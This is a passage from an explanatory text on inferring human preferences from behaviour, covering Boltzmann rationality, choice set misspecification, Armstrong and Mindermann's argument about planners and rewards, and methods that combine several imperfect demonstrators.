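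These comparisons may overstate how much the Boltzmann model hurts inference. In the random environments, the robot assumed β = 10, which makes it very confident, and log loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Ghosal and colleagues, who also simulated people who undervalued the future, found that estimating β removed much of the harm. A lower β makes the robot less sure that she dislikes the terrace, but no positive β would lead it to the truth, because she does choose the canteen more often.

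### Options that the person didn't have

Even a robot with the right model of how people choose can be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

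Some errors about which options a person has are harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from her real set of options as from the set the robot assumes. Suppose also that the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, so that it is as likely to wrongly include an option as to wrongly leave it out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the robot's expected loss, compared with knowing her real options, is then zero. Swapping the two sets turns every loss into an equal gain, so they cancel. A gain is possible because assuming the wrong set sometimes happens to move the inferred reward closer to the true one. The proof doesn't apply to a robot that always makes its mistakes in the same direction.

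The error is most harmful when the best option in the robot's model wasn't available to the person and the model also omits some options that were. Her choice may then be the worst one in the model. Suppose a visitor dislikes walking, and the only routes open to visitors are 10 and 12 corridor lengths long. She takes the shorter one. The robot's model omits the route of 12 and includes two staff corridors of 4 and 6 lengths that she couldn't use. If the robot compares rewards of −1 and +1 per length at β = 1, her choice is about 450 times as likely under +1, so the robot wrongly infers that she likes walking.

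In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a robot had to learn how much a person disliked lava and long paths. With the most harmful kind of error in its list of her options, the robot lost 2.06 units of reward on average, compared with 0.23 when the list included everything she could do plus some better options that she couldn't. The 2.06 average comes from only 24 cases, with losses as high as 24.7, so a few extreme cases dominate it.

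They suggest that designers should include too many options rather than too few, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst on the list. At the junction of corridors, adding the route of 12 lengths to the robot's list would reduce the odds in favour of pleasure from 450 to 1 to about 55 to 1, but the robot would still be badly wrong. A longer list doesn't help with the peanuts, since the robot's mistake there was to include a packet that the shopper hadn't seen.

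### Can behaviour alone reveal what someone wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't correct these errors by learning both a person's biases and her reward from her behaviour unless we make further assumptions. They use the term planner, p, for the process that turns a reward function R into a policy π. The planner includes all of the person's biases.

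1. Behaviour depends on the reward and the planner together. Even a robot that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation would learn only that p(R) = π.
2. For any reward function, some planner fits. One that outputs π whatever the reward will always do. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
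4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

For the third step, they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are nearly as simple as possible. She may want nothing and act by reflex. She may want every action she takes for its own sake and think no further ahead. Or she may always choose the action she hates most.

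A program that explains someone's movements as reflexes never has to be much longer than one that explains them as "she wants to reach door A and takes short routes." The reflex program doesn't need to list a reflex for every corner of the building. It can work out the shortest route to door A and label the result a reflex. The same is true in general because any program for a planner and a reward can produce the policy.

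If a planner p and a reward R explain a person's behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then acts as p would. The person who heads for door A might hate it and be systematically bad at avoiding it. Flipping the sign adds only a few symbols to the planner's program.

This kind of ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which is harmless while the environment stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever policy the robot chooses, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose.

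The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third has a gap, because the result holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so if flipping the signs took 20 extra bits, the reversed explanation would be about a million times less probable. But the reversed explanation could be shorter in a different language, and the robot can't learn from the person's behaviour which language to use.

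Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but call it a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. In the cup-stacking study, for example, Kwon and colleagues explained the popularity of the stable tower by people's distorted view of gains and probabilities, but the same choices could also come from people who liked certainty and chose well. A helpful robot should correct people's choices under the first explanation but not under the second.

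### Adding assumptions or other data

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a robot could still manage the task with a few normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that go beyond simplicity. People must share such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree.

Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It excludes the person who hates door A, because β can't be negative, and pure reflexes, because choices must follow Q-values. The theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that if the robot needs only the best policy for the same environment, it can rely on the much weaker assumption that people take the best action more often than any other. But this is false for the short-sighted walker, and the robot can't discover that by watching her go to the canteen.

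Another way to separate the planner from the reward is to calibrate on a known reward function, as in the study by Ghosal and colleagues. If someone reliably walks to door A when asked to, she is evidently not choosing the actions that minimize her reward. This method works provided that she plans the same way when she pursues her own aims. That is doubtful for eating or saving money, where the temptation that distorts her choices may be absent when the goal is someone else's.

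Learning a bias from many tasks has proved difficult. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with neural networks, and Chan and colleagues report that the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to the networks being less reliable than exact planning, so the result doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

A robot could also use evidence about how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. If she works out the odds from the cards, she probably wants to win money. If she judges from her opponent's confident manner that he will win, she may want to lose to charm him. Alice takes the same action in both cases but reaches it by a different calculation. To use this difference, an observer has to know what the steps of the calculation mean, and working that out for a human brain is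 itself a hard problem.

### Combining several imperfect people

Some recent methods avoid describing the planner in detail. Kim and colleagues' method keeps every reward function under which a demonstrator loses at most a tolerance ε. They extend it to several people who share a reward but each have their own tolerance. The robot keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every person's tolerance, so adding a person never enlarges the set and may shrink it.

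The method can find the right reward even if nobody is close to optimal. Suppose one visitor knows a shortcut to the canteen but takes the long way to the library, and another knows only the shortcut to the library. If a reward function made the long way to the canteen attractive in itself, the first visitor would lose more by using her shortcut than her tolerance allows, so the method rules that function out. The second visitor's behaviour likewise rules out reward functions that make the long way to the library attractive. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly correct if, for every seriously wrong reward, someone's behaviour rules it out in this way.

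One study compared its method with maximum entropy IRL on simulated grids with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. It measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the study's method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. Maximum entropy IRL fits all the recorded walks at once, and most demonstrators miss most shortcuts, so its inferred reward favors the long way round.

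In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. A small language model learned to score answers from their demonstrations. It preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average with the new method, and 32% with maximum entropy IRL. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than guessing because the wrong uses of each tool outnumbered the right ones in the data.

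Both tests suit the new method because the demonstrators' errors were complementary in exactly the way it exploits, and in the grids maximum entropy IRL used β = 1 for everyone. Kim and colleagues mention but don't test a 2025 method by Beliaev and Pedarsani that estimates each demonstrator's expertise. They prove that maximum entropy IRL can stay wrong by a fixed amount even with a separate β for each person, in cases where their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right rewards.

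Many rewards usually remain possible, including the useless one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some clearly worse policy, such as random behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead look for a reward at the centre of the set of possible rewards.

The tolerances are normative assumptions too. A tolerance is how much a person loses as measured by her true reward, which the robot is still trying to learn, so no record of her behaviour can confirm it. When the tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. For a badly short-sighted visitor, tightening could exclude the true reward while the tolerance still looked generous.
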